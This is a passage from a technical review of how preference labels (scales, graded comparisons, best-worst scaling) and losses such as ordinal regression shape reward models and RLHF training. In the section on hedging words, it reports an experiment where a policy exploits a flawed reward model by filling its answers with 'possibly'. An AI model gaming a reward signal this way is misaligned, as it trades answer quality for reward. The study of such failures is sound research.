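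These studies measure how consistently a questionnaire separates one person from another, whereas a reward model needs ratings that separate good answers from bad ones. Someone who always picks high numbers makes a questionnaire look more reliable, but makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart when raters score different responses. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores, and one study found that they contributed more on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. The evidence against using only two or three options is strong, but the case for seven over five is weaker for preference data than for questionnaires.

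A rating scale's range may matter separately from its number of steps. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored the same material on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week apart. Human and AI scores agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. Annotators could use fractions on every scale, so the 0-to-5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others.

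### Sliders and labeled categories

A slider avoids fixed categories but has a starting position, which a visual analogue scale removes by having the rater click on a blank line. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared both formats with seven labeled categories, collecting ten ratings per format for each of 100 product reviews.

A single rating had a reliability of 0.74 with either the slider or the labels, compared with 0.64 with the blank line. Averages of ten ratings correlated almost equally with the reviewers' own star ratings in all three formats, at about 0.88. The slider did better when Han and colleagues used only one rating per review and compared the results with a ranking from a more careful method. This fits the theory that averaging over raters recovers much of the detail that coarse categories lose. A finer scale helps most when a developer can afford only one rating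 per response.

These results may not extend to chatbots. Han and colleagues also collected slider ratings of replies in short dialogues, where the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. A finer scale adds little when people disagree that much.

Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, reached the opposite conclusion about the blank line. They asked 222 people to mark where a given percentage lies on a line from 0 to 100 and found smaller errors with the blank line than with sliders. Both results can be right, because Angelike and Reips tested how accurately people mark a value they already know, while Han and colleagues tested how consistently different people judge a review.

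Tick marks can act as anchors that shift the answers, according to *Slider versus Likert scales*, so tick marks at multiples of ten may well encourage heaping. Evidence on the speed of sliders is mixed. The slider was the fastest format in Han and colleagues' test, but *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field* cites research in which sliders took longer.

That field experiment gave some people a yes-or-no question and others a slider from 0 to 10, then converted slider answers below 5 to "no" and those above 5 to "yes". The converted answers differed from the direct yes-or-no answers. This confirms a weakness of experiments, such as the one by Kagrecha and colleagues, that derive coarse labels from fine ratings instead of asking people again.

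### The best and worst of four

Best–worst scaling asks people to pick the best and the worst of several items, usually four. If someone chooses A as the best of four answers and D as the worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) describes a simple way to turn the choices into scores:

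$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Best–worst scaling needs about twice as many sets as items to produce reliable scores. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad used it and an ordinary rating scale to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They split the annotators into two groups and compared the resulting rankings, which agreed significantly better with best–worst scaling. But the method doesn't guarantee reliable rankings. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), which used it to judge how closely related sentences are in several languages, the same kind of agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

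Best–worst scores are also coarser than they look. With twice as many sets as items and four items per set, each item appears eight times, so its score can take only 17 values. The scores are also bounded, so an answer that annotators pick as worst in all eight sets gets −1, whether it is merely clumsy or recommends a dangerous dose.

The main objection to best–worst scaling is the time and effort it requires. Han and colleagues cite a finding that it takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing categories, and they abandoned their own version for large datasets. Reading four long chatbot answers would take far more effort than reading four words.

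The method could still help with comparisons across prompts. A developer could show annotators four improvements from different conversations, such as a corrected dose and a corrected spelling, and ask which matters most and which matters least. Their answers would provide some of the information that willingness to pay is meant to capture, without requiring anyone to name a number.

### Choosing a format

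*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that 56% of the studies in one review used rating scales. It also describes evidence that relative rankings work best when combined with magnitude estimates, in which people score an item in proportion to a reference. This combination suits preference data well because annotators can choose the better answer and also indicate how much the difference matters. The table compares the main options and rates the strength of the evidence for each when applied to long chatbot answers.

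| Format | What it preserves | Where answers pile up | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which answer is better | On ties, if annotators may declare them | Low | Moderate: often more consistent than ratings, but says little about size |
| Graded comparison | The winner and a rough size, up to the top grade | On the weaker grades in most datasets | Probably little more than a choice | Moderate: stronger grades are more repeatable, in a small test |
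| Rating with five to seven labels | Rough quality, if raters share thresholds | At the top, or at both ends | One reading per answer | Strong that two or three options are too few, weak on the best number |
| Slider | Finer differences, if raters can perceive them | At the ends, the starting position and visible round numbers | Similar to labels, with mixed results on speed | Mixed: helps most with one rating per answer |
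| Blank line | The same as a slider | At the ends | Similar to a slider | Mixed: more accurate for known values, less consistent for reviews |
| Best and worst of four | Order and rough distances within the sets | At the lowest and highest scores | About 4.5 times as long as labels in one study | Good for words and sentences, weak for long answers |
| Willingness to pay | Large and small differences, including across prompts | Probably on round sums, not yet checked | 6% to 10% more time than a choice | Promising but thin: five labelers, one per pair |

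## Experiments that train reward models on graded labels

Graded labels clearly improve reward models in simulations, where a program generates the labels, but grades from real annotators bring smaller and less consistent improvements. Most of these experiments score a reward model by how often it picks the better response, so they provide little evidence about whether the gaps between its rewards are the right size. Numbers without a source are calculated from published figures or invented as examples.

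### Simulated labels with two, three and five options

Liu and colleagues proved that finer unbiased labels reduce the risk of overfitting, and tested this on a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs of responses. They had a large reward model score every response and treated the scores as the truth, which gave each pair an exact probability that one response is better. They used a program to draw coarser labels from these probabilities, then trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, as reward models on those labels.

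For each pair, the program chose at random between the two options nearest to the exact probability, with odds that made the average label equal that probability. The table shows the labels it would draw for a pair with a probability of 0.7. The last two columns give the models' accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs come from outside the training data.

| Label format | Labels for a pair at 0.7 | Variance | Llama | Gemma |
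|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 (70%) or 0 (30%) | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 1 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 0.8 (67%) or 0.5 (33%) | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0.7 | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option, which raised Llama's accuracy by 3.5 points. Going from three options to exact probabilities added only 1.8. This fits the variances in the example, where the tie option removes about 70% of the noise. Each accuracy is an average over five training runs, and most differences between formats are much larger than the variation between runs. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, however, accuracy was between 93% and 94% for every format.

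The advantage of finer labels also depends on the loss. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops pushing the reward gap up once it reaches a set margin. Exact labels then beat binary ones by 2.2 points instead of 5.3, and the tie option added only 0.4. They set the margin to 2, so the loss is smallest at a gap of 2 whether 55% or 95% of people prefer the response. Finer labels make training less noisy under this loss, but the model can't learn from them how strong a preference is.

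### Why real labels would probably help less

Before drawing the labels, Liu and colleagues divided the large model's reward gaps by 6.7, because its original probabilities were nearly all close to 1. This turns a probability of 99% into 67%. They chose 6.7 so that preference strengths would resemble those in real datasets and about half of the three-option labels would be ties. If half are ties, the average probability is 75%, and a quarter of the binary labels are wrong. There was therefore much more noise for finer labels to remove than there would have been with pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

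The program was also unrealistic because it never chose the weaker response when a tie was an option, whereas real annotators sometimes do. If 50% of annotators chose A, 40% a tie and 10% B, the labels would still average 0.7, but their variance would be 0.11 instead of 0.06.

Some of the gain may come from imitation. The scoring model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so a small model trained on its exact probabilities was learning to imitate the benchmark's top performer. Human annotators can't supply such labels, however fine their rating scale.

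The simulation therefore suggests that if people's labels are unbiased and their opinions are divided, adding a tie option should help a good deal and adding further options should help a little.

### What ties do to the reward gaps

In a second simulation, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The last column shows Gemma's loss against the exact probabilities. A model that gave both responses in every pair an even chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.69.

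| Share of ties | Llama accuracy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that including some ties improves the model. The evidence for this is weak for RewardBench accuracy, because the results vary about as much as repeated runs do. The table does show that developers could replace up to three quarters of the decided pairs with ties and lose almost no accuracy.

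The share of ties had a large effect on the loss. Without ties, every label favored the response that the scoring model rated higher, so nothing limited the reward gaps, and Gemma became far too confident. Making a quarter of the pairs ties prevented this. When all the pairs were ties, the model could fit them by giving every response the same reward, and it learned nothing useful.

Lin and colleagues got better reward models by discarding pairs with small gaps, which is compatible with these results because their labels were binary. They calculate that estimating the probability for an evenly split pair to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 97 annotations, and most datasets have one per pair. A binary label therefore records such a pair as a win for a random side, which can harm training. A tie label can make the same pair useful by giving it the correct value of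 0.5.

### Losses that use the grade

Real grades contain information that a simulated probability doesn't. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to choose "slightly better" only when two responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, for example when one was a little clearer. "Much better" was for cases where only one answer was correct, or where the two differed greatly in readability. A loss that uses these grades can therefore distinguish most factual errors from most clumsy sentences.

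Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap in favor of the preferred response, and $k$ the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which Llama 2's developers introduced, asks for a gap larger than a margin $m_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m_k)$$

Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m_k \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

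Setting $m_k$ to 1, 2 and 3 is the same as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. The pair has more influence on training, but this doesn't specify a larger gap between its two rewards.

The soft-label loss gives each grade a target probability $p_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p_k \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p_k)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

All three losses require the developer to choose a number for each grade in advance.

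### From a tie model to ordinal regression

The Rao–Kupper model, which assumes that judges can't perceive differences smaller than a threshold $\eta$, offers a way to learn such numbers. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both kinds of win:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\Delta + \eta) - \sigma(\Delta - \eta)$$

In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.67 and a threshold of 1.52, this gives the observed tie rate of 60%. A developer can train a reward model by minimizing $-\log P$ for the outcome the annotator chose. Liu and colleagues object that the threshold is an extra setting to tune, that a reward model does not need to predict ties, and that extending the model to five grades would be complicated.

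Ordinal regression answers most of these objections by learning the thresholds from the data. With three grades on each side and a tie in the middle, it needs three positive thresholds and three negative ones, which match the positive ones in size if the scale is symmetric. With one threshold on each side, it is the Rao–Kupper model. Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression to reward modeling.

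Suppose the thresholds are $\tau_1 = 0.5$, $\tau_2 = 1.5$ and $\tau_3 = 3$, and the reward model gives A a gap of 1 over B. An annotator perceives this gap with some random error, which follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the perceived gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is $\sigma(\Delta - \tau)$, which is 62% for 0.5, 38% for 1.5 and 12% for 3. The probability of a grade is the difference between two neighboring values:

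$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau_k) - \sigma(\Delta - \tau_{k+1})$$

The annotator therefore rates A "slightly better" with probability 62% − 38% = 24%, "better" with probability 38% − 12% = 26%, and "much better" with probability 12%, since there is no higher threshold. The perceived gap exceeds −0.5 in 82% of cases, so the probability of a tie is 82% − 62% = 20%. The three grades that favor B make up the remaining 18%.

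If the annotator clicks "slightly better", the loss is $-\log 0.245$, or 1.41. The gap of 1 is at the midpoint of that label's interval, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so raising or lowering the gap would increase the loss. If the annotator clicks "much better", the loss is 2.13 and training raises the gap. Training also moves the thresholds. If annotators use "slightly better" more often than the model predicts, widening the interval for that label reduces the loss.

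The next table compares the losses at this gap of 1. The push is how much the loss falls per unit increase in the gap. The last column shows where the gap would settle if every annotator gave the pair the same grade and training continued indefinitely.

| Loss | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "better" | Push from "much better" | Final gaps for unanimous grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Unlimited for all three |
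| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Unlimited for all three |
| Scaled by 1, 2 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 | Unlimited for all three |
| Soft label of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94 |
| Ordinal regression | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00, 2.25 and unlimited |

Ordinal regression deals with the problem of unanimous labels by treating each grade differently. If all annotators find A slightly better because B contains a clumsy sentence, the reward gap settles at 1. If they all find A much better because B contains a dangerous error, the gap keeps growing. Margin and scaled losses also favor a larger gap for the dangerous error, but only because training stops while the gaps are still growing.

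### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Ordinal regression allows a model to lower its loss without changing its ranking. If we multiply every reward and every threshold by 10, the gap of 1 becomes 10, and the interval for "slightly better" runs from 5 to 15. The probability of "slightly better" rises from 24% to 99% because the random error is now tiny compared with the interval, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.01.

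Afsharrad and colleagues prove that a model that puts every training pair in the right interval can always lower its loss by expanding the scale, so no finite solution is best. Contradictory labels would normally limit this growth, but a large reward model can memorize much of a small dataset. Without a penalty, the thresholds in their training run grew until the run ended.

Their remedy is to add a penalty on the squared thresholds to the total loss:

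$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_k \tau_k^2$$

A penalty on larger thresholds now stops them from growing, and the rewards stop growing too because they have to fit between the thresholds. The best values of $\lambda$ lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable periods, and Afsharrad and colleagues excluded versions of the model saved during a jump. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the thresholds settled early.

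As a side effect, the penalty partly determines the scale of the model's rewards, so the developer's choice of $\lambda$ influences how large a "slightly better" gap looks. This is harmless within one model but makes gap sizes hard to compare between models.

### How well ordinal regression picks winners

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to test subtle differences and the influence of style, for a total of 12 settings. They tried the symmetric version of ordinal regression described above, a version with independent thresholds on the two sides, and an "all-threshold" loss, which adds up a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap.

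| Method | Average accuracy | Settings with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression looks like the best choice, but its lead over the scaled loss is only 1.7 points, and each result comes from a single training run. In the paper's experiment with labels shifted by one grade, the average RewardBench score was 82.9% with half of the labels shifted, 80.8% with three quarters and 84.6% with all of them. Corrupting more labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of two to four points between single runs may well be chance.

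The poor results of the asymmetric version are also suspicious. It did worse than the symmetric version in 10 of the 12 settings, by an average of 3.5 points, even though it could have learned the same thresholds and three extra parameters can hardly cause serious overfitting in a model with billions. Unstable training seems a more likely explanation than the one Afsharrad and colleagues give, which is that human preferences are symmetric. The data are also somewhat asymmetric, since Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. If the order of the responses was random, separate thresholds could absorb this preference for the second position and keep it out of the rewards.

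Two details make the comparison less even. The HelpSteer2 data that Afsharrad and colleagues describe contain 9,125 pairs, about 2,000 more than NVIDIA kept after removing the pairs that averaged to zero. Ordinal regression can learn from those extra pairs, but a loss scaled by the grade gives them zero weight, so some of ordinal regression's advantage may come from using more data. The published formula for the all-threshold loss also puts ties and "slightly better" in the same interval. If the code contains the same mistake, the experiment didn't test that loss fairly.

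### How well it predicts the grade

Predicting the annotators' grades tests more directly whether a reward model has learned the strength of preferences. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, symmetric ordinal regression predicted the exact grade, on the scale from −3 to 3, for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained models with the three older losses, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

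The table adds a simple baseline that always guesses zero, calculated from the published shares of each grade in the full dataset.

| Method | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Always guess zero | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
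| Margin loss, thresholds fitted later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

Ordinal regression clearly learned something about preference strength, although its 72.5% is less impressive given that a constant guess achieves 55%. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, about 85% within one level, but this was measured on HelpSteer3 validation pairs that were also used to help select the best version of the model.

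Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards can't replace learning them during training. However, all three of those models did worse than guessing zero every time, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The thresholds were based on gaps for the models' own training pairs, where the models had probably become overconfident. With the margin loss, for instance, 77.8% of predictions were within one level on the training pairs, but only 48.7% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test, and it would be easy because there are only a few thresholds to fit.

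### Smaller errors on a smaller scale

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that ordinal regression makes much smaller mistakes. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average reward gap of 3.83. The ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.50. They argue that confident mistakes could badly mislead the language model during reinforcement learning.

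The 87% figure comes from comparing raw reward gaps without adjusting for their scale. The threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while a plain Bradley–Terry model has no such penalty. The rewards from NVIDIA's best comparison-based model, for example, ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. If the plain model's gaps averaged 9.2 when it was right and 3.8 when it was wrong, and the ordinal model's averaged 1.2 and 0.5, the ordinal model's mistakes would be 87% smaller, but so would its correct gaps. Adjusting the penalty used in reinforcement learning would then remove the difference. Dividing each model's average wrong gap by its average correct gap would show whether the ordinal model's mistakes are smaller relative to its scale.

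The plain model seems overconfident, since a gap of 3.83 under its own Bradley–Terry formula means it assigned a 98% probability to the wrong response being preferred. The ordinal model also made 35% fewer mistakes, a comparison that doesn't depend on reward scale but comes from only one run of each model.

The experiment with shifted labels has a similar weakness. Each shift was equally likely to go up or down, so the shifts were random noise, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe them as systematic and argue that the learned thresholds absorb them. The shifts also never reversed which response won, because moving "slightly better" by one level produces either "better" or a tie, and the benchmarks count only which response wins. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead replaced labels with random grades, which can reverse the winner, the RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with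 a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half.

A better test would shift all the labels in one direction. The thresholds could move to compensate if annotators exaggerate every preference by one grade, but only the asymmetric version could compensate if they favor the second response by one grade.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, provides the best-matched test of training on ratings versus training on comparisons. Both kinds of label covered the same responses, and all the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments.

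| Training method | Started from Llama 3.1 | Started from the helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Regression on all five rated qualities | 92.4% | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin loss | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best models of each type scored 93.0% and 92.7% on RewardBench, a difference well within chance error for a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little, provided the loss uses all the information in the labels. The scaled loss beat the plain one by 1.2 points, which weakly supports the second part of that claim. The scaled loss did better on choosing between good and great chat answers (83.5% against 80.3%) and on safety (93.2% against 90.5%), but worse on math and coding (96.0% against 97.9%).

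The best result came from training on ratings first and on scaled comparisons afterwards. Training the regression model further with the plain or margin loss didn't improve it, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, the scaled model's 0.7-point lead over the regression model is small for a benchmark of this size. ExPO, a technique that exaggerates the weight changes from the second stage of training, raised the score to 94.1%, the top of the RewardBench ranking in October 2024.

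Ratings have a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The regression model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original scale, where 4 is a perfectly helpful answer. A developer can therefore discard all answers that score below 3. Rewards learned from comparisons are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

The margin loss has received mostly little attention since Llama 3's developers dropped it. In Wang and colleagues' test, reward models that started from Llama 3.1 did no better with the margin loss than with the plain loss. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, so a developer choosing between the two could reasonably try both.

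### One set of thresholds for every rater

All these methods assume that a grade means the same thing whoever gives it. Even ordinal regression, which learns the thresholds between grades, learns one set for all raters. Random differences between raters act as noise and do limited harm, but consistent differences between groups of raters can distort the rewards.

Suppose the learned thresholds are again 0.5, 1.5 and 3, but the lawyers who judge legal answers are cautious and say "slightly better" for any difference up to 3. If two recipes differ in quality by 2.25, raters call one "better" and the model learns a reward gap of about 2.25. If two legal answers differ by the same amount, the lawyers call one "slightly better" and the model learns a gap of about 1, so it underestimates quality differences between legal answers.

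Separate thresholds for each rater would correct this if the lawyers also judged some of the recipes. But the HelpSteer2 grades are rounded averages of several people's votes, so they no longer show each person's thresholds.

Kagrecha and colleagues show how much information about raters might help. They surveyed 39 people and tried to predict how 19 of them answered a question from the answers of some of the other 20. They did this with eleven-point, five-point and binary answers. The simple method pulled the distribution of the available answers towards the typical distribution. The other method used a small neural network, trained on other questions to relate each person's answers to those of the group.

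With five-point answers, the network needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method, for example 10 instead of 18. With eleven points it needed 54% fewer. With binary answers it needed 17 people instead of 18.

Fine scales help because they reveal each rater's habits. If someone who usually answers −4 gives a −1, the rest of the group probably feels quite positive. The binary version records both answers as "no", and averaging counts the −1 as just another negative opinion. A finer scale is therefore more useful to a developer who tracks who gave each answer.

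The reduction in people needed is smaller for the quantity that matters most in reward modeling, the share of the group that leans each way. When Kagrecha and colleagues predicted only that share, the network needed 29% fewer people on a five-point scale and 36% fewer on an eleven-point scale. The network also has to be trained on questions that many people have answered. In their example with 10,000 questions, the simple method uses 20 people per question, or 200,000 answers. The network needs 14 people per question plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training questions, or 160,000 answers in total, which is 20% fewer.

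Preference datasets are less suited to this method. Everybody in the experiment answered every question, whereas NVIDIA collected three to five votes per pair and large projects spread the work over many annotators, so the network would have to work with most answers missing. Kagrecha and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they assume that better estimates of opinion would produce better rewards. They expect finer scales to stop helping eventually, because people given a hundred points may answer only in multiples of five or ten.

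## Whether fine differences in reward help the trained policy

A reward model can contain too much detail as well as too little. Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a continuous reward still scores them differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these spurious differences harm the policy (the language model being trained) and that developers should group similar rewards before using them. The paper's experiments support this for some reward models. Other experiments favor finer rewards, and only one of those covered here starts from people's ratings on a scale. As before, numbers without a source are calculations or invented examples.

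### Equal answers with unequal rewards

One prompt in the paper asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Six of the eight candidate answers are correct and deserve the same reward, but ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave them widely varying rewards.

| Answer | Correct | ArmoRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
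| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher reward. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get the same reward, and oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. Continuous rewards are almost never identical, so any difference up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ counts as a tie in both measures.

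With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM puts the correct answer ahead in 7 of the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, a discriminative ability of 58%. In the other 16 pairs, the answers are equally good, with both correct in 15 pairs and both incorrect in one. ArmoRM ties only 3 of these 16, a specificity of 19%. Another public model, Skywork V1, has a discriminative ability of 83% on this prompt. But it gives Djokovic −1.3 and Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score is lower than the −18.8 it gives the incorrect answer Jack Sock.

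Small differences in reward can strongly affect training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It usually subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four equally good answers get rewards of 7.0, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.2, the results are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 10 would give the same results, so a meaningless difference can affect the policy as strongly as an important one.

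### What a well-placed cut achieves

Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a simple model in which true quality $u$ is a whole number, such as 0 for wrong and 1 for right, and the reward is

$$r = s\,u + d + \eta$$

Here $s$ is the distance between neighboring classes, $d$ is a constant and $\eta$ is noise spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The noise is never large enough to put a worse answer ahead, so the reward model would get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. With the tolerance measured in units of $s$, its discriminative ability between neighboring classes is $1 - \epsilon^2/2$ and its specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. Their average is

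$$T(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \frac{3}{4}\epsilon^2$$

At a tolerance of zero, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0, so their average is 1/2. The average peaks at 5/6 when the tolerance is 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. If the developer instead gives a reward of 1 to everything above the midpoint between the two classes and 0 to everything below, both measures equal 1.

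The score is perfect only if the cut is in the right place. A cut through the middle of a class gives different rewards to half of the equally good pairs in it. If half of the equal pairs are good and half are bad, a cut that is off by more than about 18% of the distance between the classes scores below 5/6, the best raw score.

It also depends on the noise having a sharp limit. With bell-shaped noise no cut is perfect, but Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint still gives a higher average at every tolerance below 1. When the classes are three standard deviations of noise apart, the midpoint scores 0.87 and the raw reward scores at most 0.80. The midpoint's advantage disappears as the reward model approaches perfection.

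I find the assumption of distinct classes harder to accept than the assumptions about noise. A name either belongs to a Wimbledon winner or doesn't, but explanations vary in clarity by degrees. If no two answers are exactly equal, grouping them discards some real differences.

### Grouping rewards by uncertainty

Developers don't know where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of sampled answers, using a method they call reward clustering:

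1. Score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units (dropout). The variation between the four scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for answer $i$.
2. For every pair of answers, estimate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen width $\Delta$.
3. Merge answers into clusters, requiring this probability to exceed a minimum $p^*$ for every pair within a cluster.
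4. Replace the rewards with whole numbers in the order of the clusters' average rewards.

If $m$ is the difference between two rewards and $v = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$, the probability in the second step is

$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{v}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - m}{v}\right)$$

For Skywork V1, the paper uses a width of 10 and a minimum probability of 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, Djokovic at −1.3 and Hsieh at −8.2 have an 86% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so they can share a cluster. For seven of the Wimbledon answers, the method puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper cluster, and Cabal and Farah in the lower one with the two incorrect answers. Clustering removes the spurious differences among the first three, but it can't fix the scores of Cabal and Farah, which are correct answers that the reward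 model scored like wrong ones.

The next table shows results on the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where prompts have several correct answers. The tolerance is 10% of the spread of rewards on each prompt. The last column shows results from cutting at the median.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered | Average, raw → clustered | Average, median cut |
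|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 64.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 63.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 62.9% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 62.2% |

Clustering raised the average for all four models, but the median cut lowered it for all four, so coarseness by itself evidently doesn't help. A stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every incorrect one, also shows a larger loss than the table does. It fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM.

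It isn't clear how much the dropout step contributes. Viswanathan and colleagues found that using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout samples made no difference. But clustering scored only about 70.9% in that test, nearly the same as the raw rewards, so clustering apparently did very little there. The width may matter more, and they chose it using 13 handwritten prompts. Merging all rewards within a fixed distance, without dropout, would be a useful comparison.

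### A reward for saying "possibly"

Viswanathan and colleagues built a flawed reward model to test whether spurious differences harm a policy. In 80% of its training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "maybe".

A policy trained on the raw rewards first became better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. Its answer to a riddle began as "most likely a Casino", but by step 112 it used the word "possibly" throughout. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on a sensible answer by step 64 and kept it. Reducing the share of hedging pairs to 10% lessened the damage but didn't remove it. Clipping the most extreme rewards worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

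This is good evidence that a policy can exploit a small, consistent preference at the expense of a larger one. But clustering doesn't distinguish spurious small preferences from valid ones. If the 20% had favored clearer wording instead of hedging, clustering would probably have suppressed that preference too.

### The 24 comparisons

The more realistic test used the four public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of checkable tasks and ordinary chat prompts. The benchmarks were IFEval for following instructions, GSM8K for school math and MATH for harder problems. Four reward models, three benchmarks and two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original model gave 24 comparisons, each based on three runs per method. By the paper's count, discretization improved 10 results by more than one standard deviation and made no significant difference to the other 14.

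The MATH results show where it helped. The original model scored 47.2.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw → clustered | Strong penalty, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
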